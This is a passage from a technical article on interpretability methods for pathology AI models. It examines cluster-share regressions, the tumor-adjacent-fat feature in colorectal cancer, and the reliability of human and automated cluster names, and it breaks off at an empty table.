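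These are adjusted R-squared values. Ordinary R-squared can only stay the same or rise when a regression gets another predictor, even if the predictor is random noise. The adjustment charges for each one:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of cases and p is the number of predictors. With 200 meaningless predictors, ordinary R-squared would average about 0.16 in the first validation set and 0.27 in the second, while adjusted R-squared would average zero. Converting the published adjusted values back to ordinary R-squared gives about 0.77 and 0.85 for all 200 clusters. With ten clusters, the adjustment makes little difference.

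The team picked those ten by forward stepwise selection. The procedure first tries each of the 200 clusters alone and keeps the one that gives the highest R-squared. It then tries each of the remaining 199 alongside the first, keeps the best addition, and repeats this until it has ten. This takes much less computation than comparing every possible set of ten, but it can miss a pair of clusters that are informative only in combination. It also tends to skip a cluster that closely duplicates one already chosen, so a cluster's absence from the ten doesn't mean that it is unrelated to the model's scores.

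The adjustment corrects for the number of clusters in the regression, which is ten, but not for the search through 200 candidates to find them. If all 200 were noise, the best ten would still reach an R-squared of around 0.04 in the first set and 0.07 in the second, by a rough calculation that treats the candidates as independent. Chance in the search can therefore explain only a small part of the 0.57 or 0.61.

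### Two fits, not one prediction

Wulczyn and colleagues report separate coefficients for each validation set, so they fitted the regression twice. Each R-squared measures how well the coefficients fit the cases used to estimate them, not how well they would predict the scores of new cases.

All ten coefficients had the same sign in both sets, which is reassuring. TAF's coefficient was fairly steady. With the other nine shares held equal, one extra percentage point of TAF went with a risk score 0.23 standard deviations higher in the first set and 0.29 higher in the second. Some others changed a lot. The coefficient for cluster 101, intermediate-grade tumor with irregular tubules, was −0.23 in the first set and −0.04 in the second, where it was no longer statistically significant. If two cases differ by five percentage points in this cluster, the first regression predicts that their risk scores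 differ by 1.2 standard deviations, and the second predicts 0.2.

A test on held-out cases would show how much this matters. The team could choose the ten clusters and their coefficients on the tuning set, freeze both, and predict the scores in each validation set. The R-squared would then be

1 − Σᵢ(Sᵢ − Ŝᵢ)² / Σᵢ(Sᵢ − S̄)²

where Sᵢ is a case's actual risk score, Ŝᵢ is the prediction from the frozen regression and S̄ is the average score. Unlike the R-squared of an ordinary fit, this one can fall below zero, if the frozen regression does worse than guessing the average every time. A result close to 0.57 would mean that the relationship carries over to new patients. A much lower one would mean that each set needs its own coefficients, and the explanation would then be partly a description of one sample.

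The team planned its survival analyses in advance. It ran the analyses of what the model responds to after applying the model to the validation sets, and it describes them as exploratory. The pathologists who described the clusters didn't know the scores or the outcomes, so these couldn't bias their descriptions, but this blinding didn't limit which regressions the analysts could try. A repeat with the analysis fixed beforehand would be more convincing.

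### What the regression can show

The model's design makes it possible to work out what such a regression measures. The following derivation is not in the 2021 paper, but it follows from the architecture that the paper describes. Suppose a case has n patches, and the first model turns patch i into an embedding hᵢ. The model averages the embeddings and then applies a list of weights b, so the case score is

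S = b · (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ (b · hᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ = b · hᵢ is the score of patch i alone. Now sort the patches into clusters, using any method at all. If cluster c has n_c patches in this case, its share is s_c = n_c / n. Writing m_c for the average score of those patches gives

S = Σ_c s_c m_c

The case score is the sum, over clusters, of the cluster's share times its average patch score in that case.

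Suppose 10% of a case's patches belong to TAF and have an average score of 2.76, while the other 90% average −0.40. The case score is 0.10 × 2.76 + 0.90 × (−0.40) = 0.276 − 0.360 = −0.084. Without the TAF patches, it would be −0.40, so they raise the score by 0.316. According to the Wulczyn and colleagues preprint, half the stage II cases in the first validation set and 38% in the second had no TAF, so differences in risk among those patients must come from other clusters.

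The derivation requires a plain average followed by a linear layer, which the published model's average-pooling and Cox layers provide. However, the final system combines five such models. If it averages their outputs, the sum still holds, with each patch's score averaged over the five. If it takes the median, the sum is only approximate, because the median of several averages needn't equal the average of the medians. The group's earlier system for ten cancer types did take a median, of 50 predictions, and Wulczyn and colleagues trained that system to output probabilities for four time intervals, which also breaks the linearity. The five colorectal models also differed in how generously the tumor region was drawn during development. The sum probably describes the 2021 scores closely, but the published details don't guarantee that it is exact.

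In some other models it is clearly exact. In *Multimodal deep learning to predict prognosis in adult and pediatric brain tumors*, the network scores each patch separately and averages the scores to get the patient's score. *No negatives needed* (2025) describes a family of models that score patches independently and then pool the results, sometimes just by taking the mean.

Many current pathology models use attention instead of weighting all patches equally. As *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (2024) explains, an attention-based model weights each patch's embedding by the patch's importance to the prediction, then adds up the weighted embeddings. If the last layer is linear, each cluster's average score counts in proportion to its share of the attention instead of its share of the patches. Suppose that the TAF patches in the example get half of the attention.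 The case score becomes 0.5 × 2.76 + 0.5 × (−0.40) = 1.18, even though the tissue is the same. For these models, a regression on each cluster's share of the patches leaves out the attention weights, so researchers would do better to use each cluster's total attention.

### What the regression leaves out

The sum holds in every case if each case has its own averages m_c. A regression, however, gives each cluster one coefficient for all cases. Writing μ_c for a cluster's average over all patients, the score splits into two parts:

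S = Σ_c s_c μ_c + Σ_c s_c (m_c − μ_c)

A regression on all the shares can reproduce the first part completely. The second part arises because patches in the same cluster get higher scores in one patient than in another. The regression explains some of this variation if it correlates with the shares, and the rest remains unexplained and lowers R-squared.

Suppose two cases each have 10% TAF patches, and the other patches average −0.40 in both. If the TAF patches average 1.66 in the first case and 3.74 in the second, the scores are −0.194 and 0.014. If the remaining cluster shares also match, any regression on cluster shares must predict the same score for both cases.

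Wulczyn and colleagues suggest that the roughly 20% of variation left over from all 200 clusters reflects features that their method missed. If the sum in the derivation is exact, those features must vary within clusters, such as a detail of the cell nuclei that a network trained on ordinary photographs doesn't detect. The ten-cluster regression also ignores differences among the other 190 clusters, which the pathologists didn't describe. Adding those clusters raised R-squared by 0.16 and 0.19, so the described clusters account for about 60% of the variation, compared with 73% to 80% for all 200.

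Average patch scores are a better guide than the coefficients to how the first model treats a particular kind of patch. TAF patches score about 3.2 above the average for outlined "other tumor", while cluster 144's patches score only 0.4 below it. Yet cluster 144's coefficient is larger in magnitude, at −0.35 against 0.23 for TAF in the first set. This is likely because cluster shares rise and fall together. A tumor with many well-formed tubules probably has other low-scoring tissue too, and the coefficient for cluster 144 reflects all of it.

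Neither measurement shows what in a patch raises its score. A TAF patch contains fat, small groups of moderate- to high-grade tumor cells and a little scar-like stroma, and the 2.76 is a score for the whole patch. Clusters 23 and 96 allow a rough comparison. They also show small groups of high-grade tumor cells, but their descriptions don't mention fat, and both average 0.74. The difference of about two points seems to come from the fat or something that accompanies it. Testing whether the fat itself is responsible would require altering or removing it and scoring the patch again.

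### Why a high R-squared is weak evidence for a name

The regression doesn't use the clusters' names, so swapping the labels on the TAF cluster and cluster 144 would leave every coefficient and R-squared unchanged. The fit is evidence that the clusters track the score, but the claim that "tumor cells beside fat" correctly describes one of them needs separate evidence.

Having more clusters makes this problem worse. As clusters get smaller, the patches inside each one tend to become more alike, so the shares can follow the score more closely. This happens with almost any way of dividing tissue finely by appearance, including ways no pathologist could describe. Even among the ten selected clusters, one consists largely of out-of-focus regions.

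*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same difficulty in explaining networks through concepts. It distinguishes a concept merely related to a prediction from a set of concepts sufficient to recover it. Several concepts can each be mildly related to the output while the most important one goes undiscovered. The usual measure of sufficiency, called completeness, is how well one can reconstruct the model's predictions from the concept scores alone. The R-squared for the 200 clusters is a measure of this kind. It would reveal whether the clusters left out most of what drives the score.

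But people may not be able to understand a complete set of concepts. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that, under strict assumptions, the most complete set comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Those directions generally mean nothing to a person. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) raises a similar objection about networks that combine named concepts with an extra, unnamed channel. Completeness can be high because the unnamed channel carries information derived from the concepts, but a person inspecting the final layer sees only that the decision depends on numbers with no meaning.

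### Comparing with random and shuffled clusters

An R-squared of 0.73 would be easier to judge next to the result for clusters that should be uninformative. Wulczyn and colleagues usefully compared the clusters with clinical features, but it is not a fair comparison, because there were only nine clinical features against 200 measurements from the same images that the model scored. Three other comparisons would be easy to run, and each would test something different.

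1. Shuffle the cases. Give each case the full set of cluster shares from another case chosen at random, then repeat the whole analysis, including the stepwise selection. Any R-squared that remains comes from the fitting and the search. It should be small, for the reasons given earlier.
2. Shuffle the patches within each case. This leaves every cluster share unchanged, so the regression gives exactly the same R-squared, but it breaks the link between a patch's appearance and its score. TAF's average would fall to roughly the average score of the cases that contain TAF. The distance between that figure and 2.76 would show how much of the high average belongs to TAF patches in particular, and how much to the patients they come from.
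3. Use random centroids. Pick 200 patches at random, assign every other patch to the nearest one, and run the regression on the resulting shares. These groups are still visually similar, but nobody has optimized their boundaries. If they reach 0.70, the original 0.73 mostly reflects the fact that 200 fine groups of similar tissue can track the score. If they reach 0.40, the k-means clusters have captured something more specific.

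The second comparison also shows why the study needed both measurements. The regression uses only the shares, so it can't show whether high scores come from the TAF patches or from other tissue in the same tumors. The patch averages can distinguish the two, and TAF's lead over the other clusters is large enough that other tissue probably doesn't account for it. Shuffling the cases or using random centroids wouldn't test whether the name fits, though a poor result on either would weaken the case that there is something to name.

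### Recent versions of the recipe

Cluster shares have remained popular, though not always for explaining another model. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Histological Grading in Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2025) grouped patches from skin cancer slides into 25 clusters and used each slide's shares to predict the tumor's grade. The embeddings came from foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections for general use. The paper tested each cluster alone, then all 25 together in a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. This penalty is an alternative to stepwise selection that keeps every cluster but shrinks the coefficients. As in the lymph node study, there was no first model to explain, so a good result would show only that the clusters carry information about the grade.

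The closest repeat of the colorectal analysis is Le's (2026) University of Turku master's thesis, *Post-hoc Interpretation of Deep Learning-based Survival Model on Colorectal Cancer*. Le studied a model that another student had built to predict five-year survival from slides of 1,381 patients in Helsinki. In this model, UNI2-h, a pathology foundation model, turns each patch into an embedding, and CLAM, an attention-based network, combines the embeddings into a prediction. The model's patient-level AUC was 0.79 in cross-validation, in which the developers repeatedly trained the model on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

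Le selected images for which the model predicted either death or survival with a probability of at least 0.8. Le took the 50 patches with the highest attention from each image and clustered their UNI2-h embeddings with k-means, then used forward stepwise selection to pick the ten clusters that best predicted the model's probability of death. When the ten were chosen from 75 clusters, they reached an R-squared of 0.739, well above the 0.57 and 0.61 in the 2021 study. Several of these clusters showed tumor surrounded by abundant scar-like stroma, which pathologists already associate with poor survival.

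Le warns against comparing the figures directly, because the datasets, models and embeddings differ. The selection of images may matter even more. Leaving out uncertain predictions splits the outcome into two groups, and a regression can then get a high R-squared just by telling them apart. Suppose half of the images have probabilities around 0.1 and half around 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05 inside each group. Knowing only an image's group would give an R-squared of 0.98. The 2021 regression covered every case, including the many with predictions in the middle.

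The result also depended heavily on the number of clusters:

| Number of clusters, k | 75 | 85 | 100 | 105 | 125 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared for the ten selected | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.636 | 0.648 | 0.484 | 0.544 |

Some decline is expected because ten clusters out of 125 cover less of the tissue than ten out of 75. But Le chose k partly because R-squared peaked there, so the reported R-squared is somewhat optimistic. That k was also the lowest value compared, and a smaller one might have scored higher still. Le had excluded smaller values because most had poor silhouette scores and their clusters mixed different tissues.

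The thesis, a student project on one hospital's patients, usefully shows that others can apply the recipe to a newer kind of model, but it is not a replication of TAF. Its patches were only about 60 micrometers wide, an eighth as wide as those in the 2021 study, so few could show a group of tumor cells together with much of the neighboring fat. The attention maps are weak evidence in the same direction. In patients the model predicted would die, the patches with the most attention were mainly in areas of invasion, including the fat around the bowel, while fat without tumor got little attention.

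### When both models share an encoder

The thesis differs from the 2021 study in another important way. UNI2-h supplied the embeddings both for the survival predictions and for the clusters, so the first and second models share an encoder. This makes a high R-squared less surprising, and for a simple model it is possible to say by how much. If the first model scores a patch by applying weights b to its shared embedding xᵢ, then a cluster's average score is the score of its centroid, b · μ_c. The difference between a patch's score and its cluster's average is b · (xᵢ − μ_c), which can't exceed the length of b times the distance from the patch to the centroid. Squaring and adding over all patches gives

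Σᵢ (rᵢ − m_c(i))² ≤ ‖b‖² J

where m_c(i) is the average score of patch i's cluster and J is the total that k-means minimizes. By making J small, k-means automatically limits how much scores can vary inside clusters, and that variation is what the regression on all clusters can't explain. With separate encoders there is no such limit. CLAM's attention makes its scores more complicated than this, so in the thesis the limit is only a rough guide.

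As a control, researchers could replace the survival model with random weights applied to the shared embeddings, average the results for each case, and measure how well the cluster shares account for these scores. If R-squared is typically 0.7 for random weights, then 0.7 for the survival model is little evidence that the clusters relate to survival. Another good test would be to regroup the patches with an unrelated encoder.

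In *Quantification-based explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning decisions*, Takagi, Takeyama and colleagues (2025) built the match between clusters and predictions into their method even more firmly. They trained a network to distinguish liver cancer from other liver tissue in patches, then clustered the network's own embeddings. The algorithm split clusters until the network had correctly classified nearly all the patches in each one, and the team kept those made up almost entirely of correctly identified cancer or correctly identified non-cancer. This selection guarantees that the clusters track the predictions, so the match can't count as a finding. It also leaves out the patches that the network got wrong, where an explanation might be most useful. Takagi and colleagues also measured the cell nuclei in each cluster and reported differences in size, shape and chromatin density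 (how densely packed the DNA looks), which gives a pathologist something to check besides the cluster's name.

Because the two models share an encoder, they also share its blind spots. Le found that the patch embeddings couldn't reliably separate types of immune cell, although some types are associated with better survival and others may not be. Among patients who died after the model had predicted survival, many high-attention patches were full of neutrophils, a common inflammatory cell. Le suspects that the model had learned to treat inflammation in general as a good sign. That mistake would be hard to detect from clusters built from the same embeddings, because they would also group the different immune cells together.

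## Giving the clusters names

k-means identifies its clusters only by number. TAF was cluster 72 until pathologists looked at some of its patches and described them, and later studies of the feature have started from their description. The words depend on who looks, which patches they see and what they have to record.

### The protocol in the colorectal study

Wulczyn and colleagues had pathologists describe only the ten clusters that stepwise selection had picked. For each cluster, the team took the 15 patches nearest the centroid, using no more than one per case. Otherwise, one patient with a large, uniform tumor could supply most of the patches, and the reviewers might name a peculiarity of that patient. The pathologists worked independently and had no information about a cluster besides its patches. The paper reports two reviewers in its methods section and three in its results, without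 explaining the difference.

Each reviewer filled in a structured form with these entries:

- the amount of tumor, stroma (connective tissue), fat and tumor-infiltrating immune cells, each as absent, low, medium or high
- the grade of the tumor, as low, intermediate or high
- the maturity of any fibrosis (scar-like tissue), as mature, intermediate or immature

The reviewers also described the tumor and the stroma in their own words.

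People writing freely tend to mention what stands out, while a form also prompts them to record what is ordinary or missing. The team could therefore report that neither fibrosis nor immune cells showed anything remarkable across the ten clusters. But the form has no entry for how the tissues are arranged, so only the free text could show whether the tumor cells in cluster 72 touched the fat or merely lay in the same patch.

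The paper's descriptions of the cluster differ on where the tumor cells are relative to fat. In the table they are "intermixed with substantial adipose", in the results they are "adjacent to" fat, and in the discussion they are "in close proximity" to fat cells. The tumor grade also differs. It is moderate or high in the table but "poorly differentiated" in the abstract. These differences are small, but a pathologist deciding whether a new patch fits the cluster could reach different answers depending on which description they used.

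### Describing every cluster: breast cancer

In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) used much the same protocol at Google Health, but had pathologists describe all the clusters. The first models here, one per protein, predict whether a breast tumor carries the estrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2, which guide the choice of treatment. Laboratories normally detect each protein with its own stain. The models predicted it from the ordinary stain, after training on regions that pathologists had marked as positive or negative by looking at both stains. Their AUCs for patches were 0.94 for ER and PR, and 0.81 for HER2.

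The team clustered patches of invasive cancer using embeddings from a separate image-similarity model. They judged by eye that 25 was the smallest number of clusters that kept each one visually consistent. Each cluster had 900 to 3,000 patches from 30 to 100 cases. Five pathologists who didn't know the models' predictions reviewed ten patches per cluster, again the ones nearest the center and all from different cases. The pathologists filled in a structured survey and added free text.

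The team then grouped the 25 clusters by the predictions for their patches. It compared clusters with the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. Suppose half the patches in one cluster have a predicted probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9, while every patch in another has 0.5. The averages are equal, but each value would have to move by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. Adding up the distances for the three proteins and repeatedly merging the closest clusters gave four groups:

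| Predicted status | Clusters | What the pathologists described |
|---|---|---|
| ER and PR high, HER2 low | 10 | Largely low- and intermediate-grade tumor; some clusters with much stroma, much fat or inflammatory cells |
| All three low | 6 | Three clusters of dense, higher-grade tumor with inflammatory cells; two with mucin and little tumor; one mostly fat |
| All three high | 2 | Dense tumor with scar-like stroma; inflammatory cells in one cluster |
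| Intermediate or mixed | 7 | Largely intermediate-grade tumor in varied arrangements; four clusters with sieve-like growth |

A single word does little to distinguish these clusters. Four of the clusters with high ER and PR predictions contain a lot of fat, but so does one cluster with low predictions for everything. Inflammatory cells appear in three of the four groups. The same comparison isn't possible in the colorectal study, because its pathologists didn't describe 190 of the clusters. All 190 score far lower than TAF, so if some of them also show tumor near fat, that phrase is too broad a name for what sets cluster 72 apart.

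Most of the associations matched what pathologists already knew, such as low-grade tumors being ER-positive. Cluster 19 was an exception. Its patches had little tumor and a lot of mucin outside the cells, and the models classified them mostly as negative for ER and PR, although studies of mucinous breast cancers find that most are positive. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such tumors and that the protein stains may be unreliable in mucinous patches. The blinding probably helped expose this likely error, because a pathologist who knew that the model called these patches ER-negative might have looked for a description that fit that result.

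Blinding does less to counter people's tendency to see and describe only the features they already know, another problem that Gamble and colleagues raise. They recommend combining several methods and getting blinded descriptions from several experts, but accept that looking at patches may never reveal some of what a model has learned. Experts with similar training may overlook the same things, so they could agree on a name and still all miss a visible feature. A survey that lists known features could make this worse. The colorectal form happened to include fat, and if it hadn't, the reviewers might have given more weight to the small groups of high-grade tumor cells.

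### Why the most central patches mislead

In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024), the pathologists who had defined SARIFA checked each TAF patch that the Google group had published for the direct contact that SARIFA requires. This contact has to involve at least one tumor gland or a group of at least five tumor cells.

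| Published patches | Patches with direct tumor-fat contact |
|---|---|
| TAF, nearest the centroid | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| TAF, random members | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| TAF, practice set | 13 of 25 (52%, misprinted as 53%) |
| TAF, test set | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Not TAF, practice and test sets | 0 of 125 (0%) |

The name "tumor cells touching fat", which anyone might reasonably choose from the top row alone, would be wrong for more than a third of the cluster's random members. This difference between the top row and the random members can hardly be luck. Counting the test patches, which the Google group also drew at random, 79 of 125 random members (63%) show contact. At that rate, 25 random patches would all show contact, as the top row does, about once in 100,000 draws.

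Reitsam and colleagues give several reasons for the mismatches. Often a strip of stroma or inflammation separated the tumor from the fat. In mucinous tumors, sometimes only the mucin reached the fat. Other patches showed inflammatory cells or ganglia (clumps of nerve cells) that look like cancer. These look-alikes are mistakes under any definition of TAF. But a patch with a strip of stroma still shows tumor cells close to fat, and only the stricter name excludes it.

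Central patches would tend to mislead even if there were nothing unusual about TAF, because a patch gets close to the centroid by being typical in every respect. Suppose a cluster has five visible traits, each present in 80% of its patches independently of the others. If each trait is a coordinate worth 1 when present and 0 when absent, the centroid is at 0.8 on all five, and the nearest patches are those with all five traits. A reviewer who sees only these patches may put every trait into the name, but only 0.8⁵ of the cluster, or 33%, has all five. The name is then too narrow. It also seems to fit the cluster better than it does, because the reviewer never sees odd members such as ganglia.

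The Google group's wording avoided some of this, because "adjacent" and "in close proximity" also fit many of the patches without contact. The 10 examples the group later published with its 2023 study of pathologists were less representative, since Reitsam and colleagues found direct contact in 9 of them. Readers who learn a feature from such examples may define it more strictly than the cluster supports. This could matter for patients, because direct contact and mere closeness may carry different risks.

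The zero in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks for treating essentially all patches with direct contact as TAF patches, as Reitsam and colleagues do. If 1% of non-TAF patches had contact, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance that a sample of 125 contained none of them, and there may be far more non-TAF patches than TAF patches. Suppose a set of 10,000 tumor patches contains 200 TAF patches, 126 of them with contact. Contact in 1% of the other 9,800 would add 98, so 44% of all patches with contact would be outside the cluster.

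### Showing reviewers the rest of the cluster

The simplest remedy is to show random members of the cluster. Five random TAF patches would include at least one without contact about 90% of the time, and 15 would almost always include one. The pathologists who described the TAF cluster saw only central patches. When the colorectal team later taught readers to recognize TAF, it used 25 central patches and 25 random ones to show how much the cluster varied.

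Borderline members are nearly as close to another centroid as to their own, and near misses lie just across the boundary between the two clusters. Comparing them tests individual words in a name. If the near misses for TAF show the same small groups of tumor cells beside muscle instead of fat, the fat belongs in the name. If they show tumor touching fat as often as the members do, something else must separate the two clusters, perhaps the amount of fat or the grade of the tumor. Random patches from outside the cluster are much easier to tell apart from members, because most of them probably differ from TAF in many ways.

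A reviewer shown all of these together might see no clear pattern to describe. It may work better for reviewers to describe the central patches first, then count how many random members fit that description. A paper could publish the count with the name. "Tumor cells touching fat, 63% of members" would have given readers of the 2021 paper more information than either phrase did alone.

### Clusters that one phrase doesn't fit

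Some clusters don't fit a single name. The published description of cluster 122 in the colorectal study is "Out of focus regions; predominantly low-grade tumor with tubule formation", which combines an image fault with a type of tissue. The description doesn't make clear whether all the patches are blurred or only some, or whether the low scores go with the blur or the tissue. The tissue could explain the low scores, since cluster 144, also low-grade tumor with tubules, has almost the same average score (−0.87, against −0.86 for cluster 122).

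A name like "tumor and fat" fits a cluster in which every patch contains both. If half the patches show only tumor and the other half only fat, the name is wrong for every patch, and splitting the cluster makes more sense. In the workflow that comes with *HistoEncoder*, a foundation model for prostate cancer slides, a pathologist inspects some patches from each cluster, labels the whole cluster if it shows one pattern, and sends it for another round of clustering if it varies too much.

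Mixed clusters can be hard to detect from prediction scores. In *CLEAR-HPV*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts whether a head and neck tumor is linked to human papillomavirus (HPV). They grouped patches into ten clusters, using either the general encoder's embeddings or the predictive network's own. The encoder's clusters mixed tissue typical of HPV-positive and HPV-negative tumors more, yet the share of patches in each cluster predicted HPV status about as well, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.84 and 0.89 for two versions based on the network's own embeddings. Part of the difference in mixing is to be expected, because the network learned its embeddings by separating those two classes.

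A cluster can also be coherent in several ways at once. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues, 2026), six art historians on the research team examined 128 visual concepts extracted from Qwen3, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), as it identified the styles of paintings. The extraction method can assign several concepts to one patch, as a sparse autoencoder does. For each concept, three historians saw the 24 patches with the strongest activation, wrote up to three short labels and rated the concept's coherence from 1 to 5. Of the 128 concepts, 93 scored 3 or higher, with moderate agreement between raters.

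One coherent concept consisted mainly of black-and-white Romantic prints, especially Gustave Doré's illustrations for the *Divine Comedy*. The model used this concept when it correctly classified a color painting by Rossetti as Romantic and when it wrongly classified Bruegel's *The Triumph of Death* as Baroque. "Black-and-white prints" would be an accurate label for the patches but a poor explanation of how the model classified Rossetti's color painting. Allowing three labels per concept helps, but it doesn't show which one mattered for a particular picture.

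### Letting a model write the names

Naming clusters takes a lot of pathologists' time, so several recent studies use models to generate the names. The art-history study compared four automatic methods against labels that historians had written without seeing the automatic ones. Two of the methods use CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image.

| Method | How it makes a label | Overall win rate |
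|---|---|---|
| Summary | GPT-5.2 describes each of the 20 top patches, then condenses the descriptions into one label | 92% |
| Contrastive | GPT-5.2 suggests up to five labels, and CLIP scores pick the one that fits these patches but not those of the five nearest concepts | 49% |
| Image similarity | The same, without the comparison to other concepts | 39% |
| Baseline | The ten words most closely tied to the concept inside the model under study | 21% |

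The judge, another language model called GPT-5.4, compared two automatic labels at a time and picked the one closer to the historians' labels. The 92% win rate therefore shows that the summary method usually beat the other automatic methods, but not how many of its labels were right. The judge and the model that wrote the labels also come from the same developer, so the judge may be biased toward familiar phrasing. Limpijankit and colleagues call the result preliminary. Still, the comparison between the two middle rows suggests that near misses help automatic naming too.

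The summary method failed on concept 53. The historians found "no discernible correlation" among its patches beyond human figures, but the automatic label described dimly lit interiors, shadowed figures, tense moments and strong backlighting. A reader with only that label would have no reason to doubt that the concept was coherent. Limpijankit and colleagues recommend automatic labels only for coherent concepts, so people still have to look at the patches first. In their set, 35 of the 128 concepts scored below 3.

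Another option is to test a name by generating images from it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for single neurons in networks that classify photographs. The method takes the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly, crops each to the region responsible and clusters the crops, so that a neuron that responds to several things can get several names. CLIP then selects names from a fixed list, and an image generator makes pictures of each. A name's score is the share of its pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" scored 98% and "small round beards" 26%, although both names came from images that activated it strongly.

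On one standard network, names from this method activated their neurons 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect. Some of that lead comes from discarding names that fail the test, since the figure was 73% without this verification step. Results were also worse on satellite photographs, which look unlike most of the generator's training data. The same idea could work for a TAF-like cluster, by generating patches from the name, passing them through the second model and counting how many land in the cluster. But a good name could fail if the generator drew the tissue inaccurately.

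### How automatic names do on medical images

For medical images, there is less evidence, and other models do most of the judging. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used GPT-4o to name features of MAIRA-2, a model that works with chest X-rays and text. GPT-4o was given only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because other researchers had questioned how reliably it could read the images. For each feature, it saw text from samples that strongly activated the feature and from an equal number that didn't activate it at all. A language model then used each name to predict whether the feature would be active on new samples. Testing on new samples is a good safeguard, but a name based on text may miss something visible in the X-rays that the text doesn't mention.

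Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to describe each feature from images. They took the 20 CT or MRI images that most activated the feature and gave MedGemma the five least alike, which guards against a name that fits only near-identical pictures. They also gave it the images' metadata, such as the body region and the patient's demographics. A separate run of MedGemma then picked from five descriptions. It ranked the right one first for 70 of 100 features from one encoder and 83 of 100 from another, compared with 20 of 100 expected from guessing.

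Those scores probably overstate how good the names are. The judge saw the same five images as the writer, so it could still choose a description of some detail that only those images shared. The wrong answers described other features picked at random, which could make them easy to rule out, since a description of an abdominal CT is easy to tell from one of a knee MRI. The 100 features were also the ones that scored highest for representing a single thing. No radiologist checked the descriptions, and the dataset left out diseased cases, so the test is little evidence of how well the method names signs of disease.

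The strongest evidence in pathology comes from a Microsoft Research paper, *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026). It describes what separates whole classes of slides, such as two types of brain tumor, rather than naming clusters. Its method, SCOPE, starts with 989 terms from the captions of pathologists' teaching videos. SCOPE expresses a slide's embedding as a combination of a few of these terms and calculates how much each contributes to the classifier's prediction. A language model then turns the results into a short description.

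Using only a few terms is essential. Scoring every term by its similarity to the image gives many unrelated terms high scores. Suppose "fat" has the embedding (1, 0), "foamy cells" has (0.8, 0.6) and a patch of pure fat has (1, 0). The similarity of "foamy cells" to the patch is 0.8, though the patch contains no foamy cells. A sparse combination has to reproduce the patch's embedding from the terms, and "fat" alone does that exactly, so "foamy cells" gets a weight of zero.

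The team tested the descriptions on 11 tumor classes for which pathologists had curated references, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a description is mostly correct and covers most of the reference. Scoring every term gave 0.11, statistically no better than the 0.09 for random terms. Keeping the 25 most similar terms for each patch gave 0.31, and SCOPE reached 0.50. SCOPE did best on clear-cell kidney cancer (0.69) and worst on a bile duct cancer (0.38). A language model did the scoring here too, but of these studies, this one gives the best reason to trust an automatic judge, because a pathologist reviewed a subset of the descriptions claim by claim and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87.

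An F1 of 0.50 still leaves much wrong or missing, even on tasks with well-known answers. Automatic naming also still has the bias that Gamble and colleagues describe, because pathologists already use the 989 terms. SCOPE can report a new feature only as an unfamiliar combination of familiar terms. The benchmark can't measure how well it would do that, because the references contain only known features and a correct description of a new one would count as a mistake.

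## Testing whether people can recognize a named feature

A name for a cluster is useful only if people can apply it to patches they haven't seen before, because otherwise pathologists can't look for the feature in new patients. Wulczyn and colleagues tested this for TAF with five readers, who learned the feature from examples and then tried to pick it out by eye.

### The 200-patch test

The readers first studied 50 patches from the TAF cluster. They then practiced on 50 more, half of them from the cluster, and saw the correct answers afterward. For the test, they judged 200 new patches, 100 drawn at random from the cluster and 100 from other tumor-containing tissue. Guessing would get about half right.

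Two of the five readers, both anatomic pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, scored 87.0% and 90.5%. The other three, whom the paper calls non-pathologists, scored 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. The two pathologists gave the same answer on 93.5% of the patches.

These are good scores for so little training, especially as the team left odd members of the cluster in the test. But all five readers co-wrote the study, so they may already have known the cluster well. One of the three "non-pathologists", David Steiner, appears among the board-certified pathologists in the later comparison of TAF with SARIFA by Reitsam and colleagues. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well outsiders, or people with no training in pathology, would do.

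The test counted a reader's answer of TAF as correct if k-means had put the patch in cluster 72, whatever the patch showed. This is direct evidence that people can learn where the cluster's boundary lies. It isn't evidence that the name is right, because the readers learned from examples and might have done just as well if the team had called the feature "type 72". It also isn't evidence that the first model relies on the feature, because the test didn't use that model's scores.

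Both pathologists got the same 16 patches wrong. The paper doesn't report this number, but it follows from the figures given. They got 26 and 19 patches wrong, or 45 mistakes in total. Because there were only two possible answers, they disagreed only when one was right and the other wrong, which happened on 13 patches. The other 32 mistakes must come from 16 patches that both got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have shared only two or three.

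Some of those 16 patches may have been hard to judge. But the pathologists may also have shared an idea of the feature that didn't match the algorithm's cluster. A pathologist who correctly rejected one of the cluster's cancer look-alikes, such as a ganglion, would be marked wrong.

### How rarity changes the result

Half of the test patches were TAF, but the feature is probably much rarer in real tumors. With 200 clusters, an even split would put 0.5% of patches in each. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 90% (accepts 90% of TAF patches) and a specificity of 90% (rejects 90% of other patches). Out of 10,000 patches, the reader would accept these:

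| Assumed share of TAF | TAF patches accepted | Other patches accepted | Accepted patches that are TAF |
|---|---|---|---|
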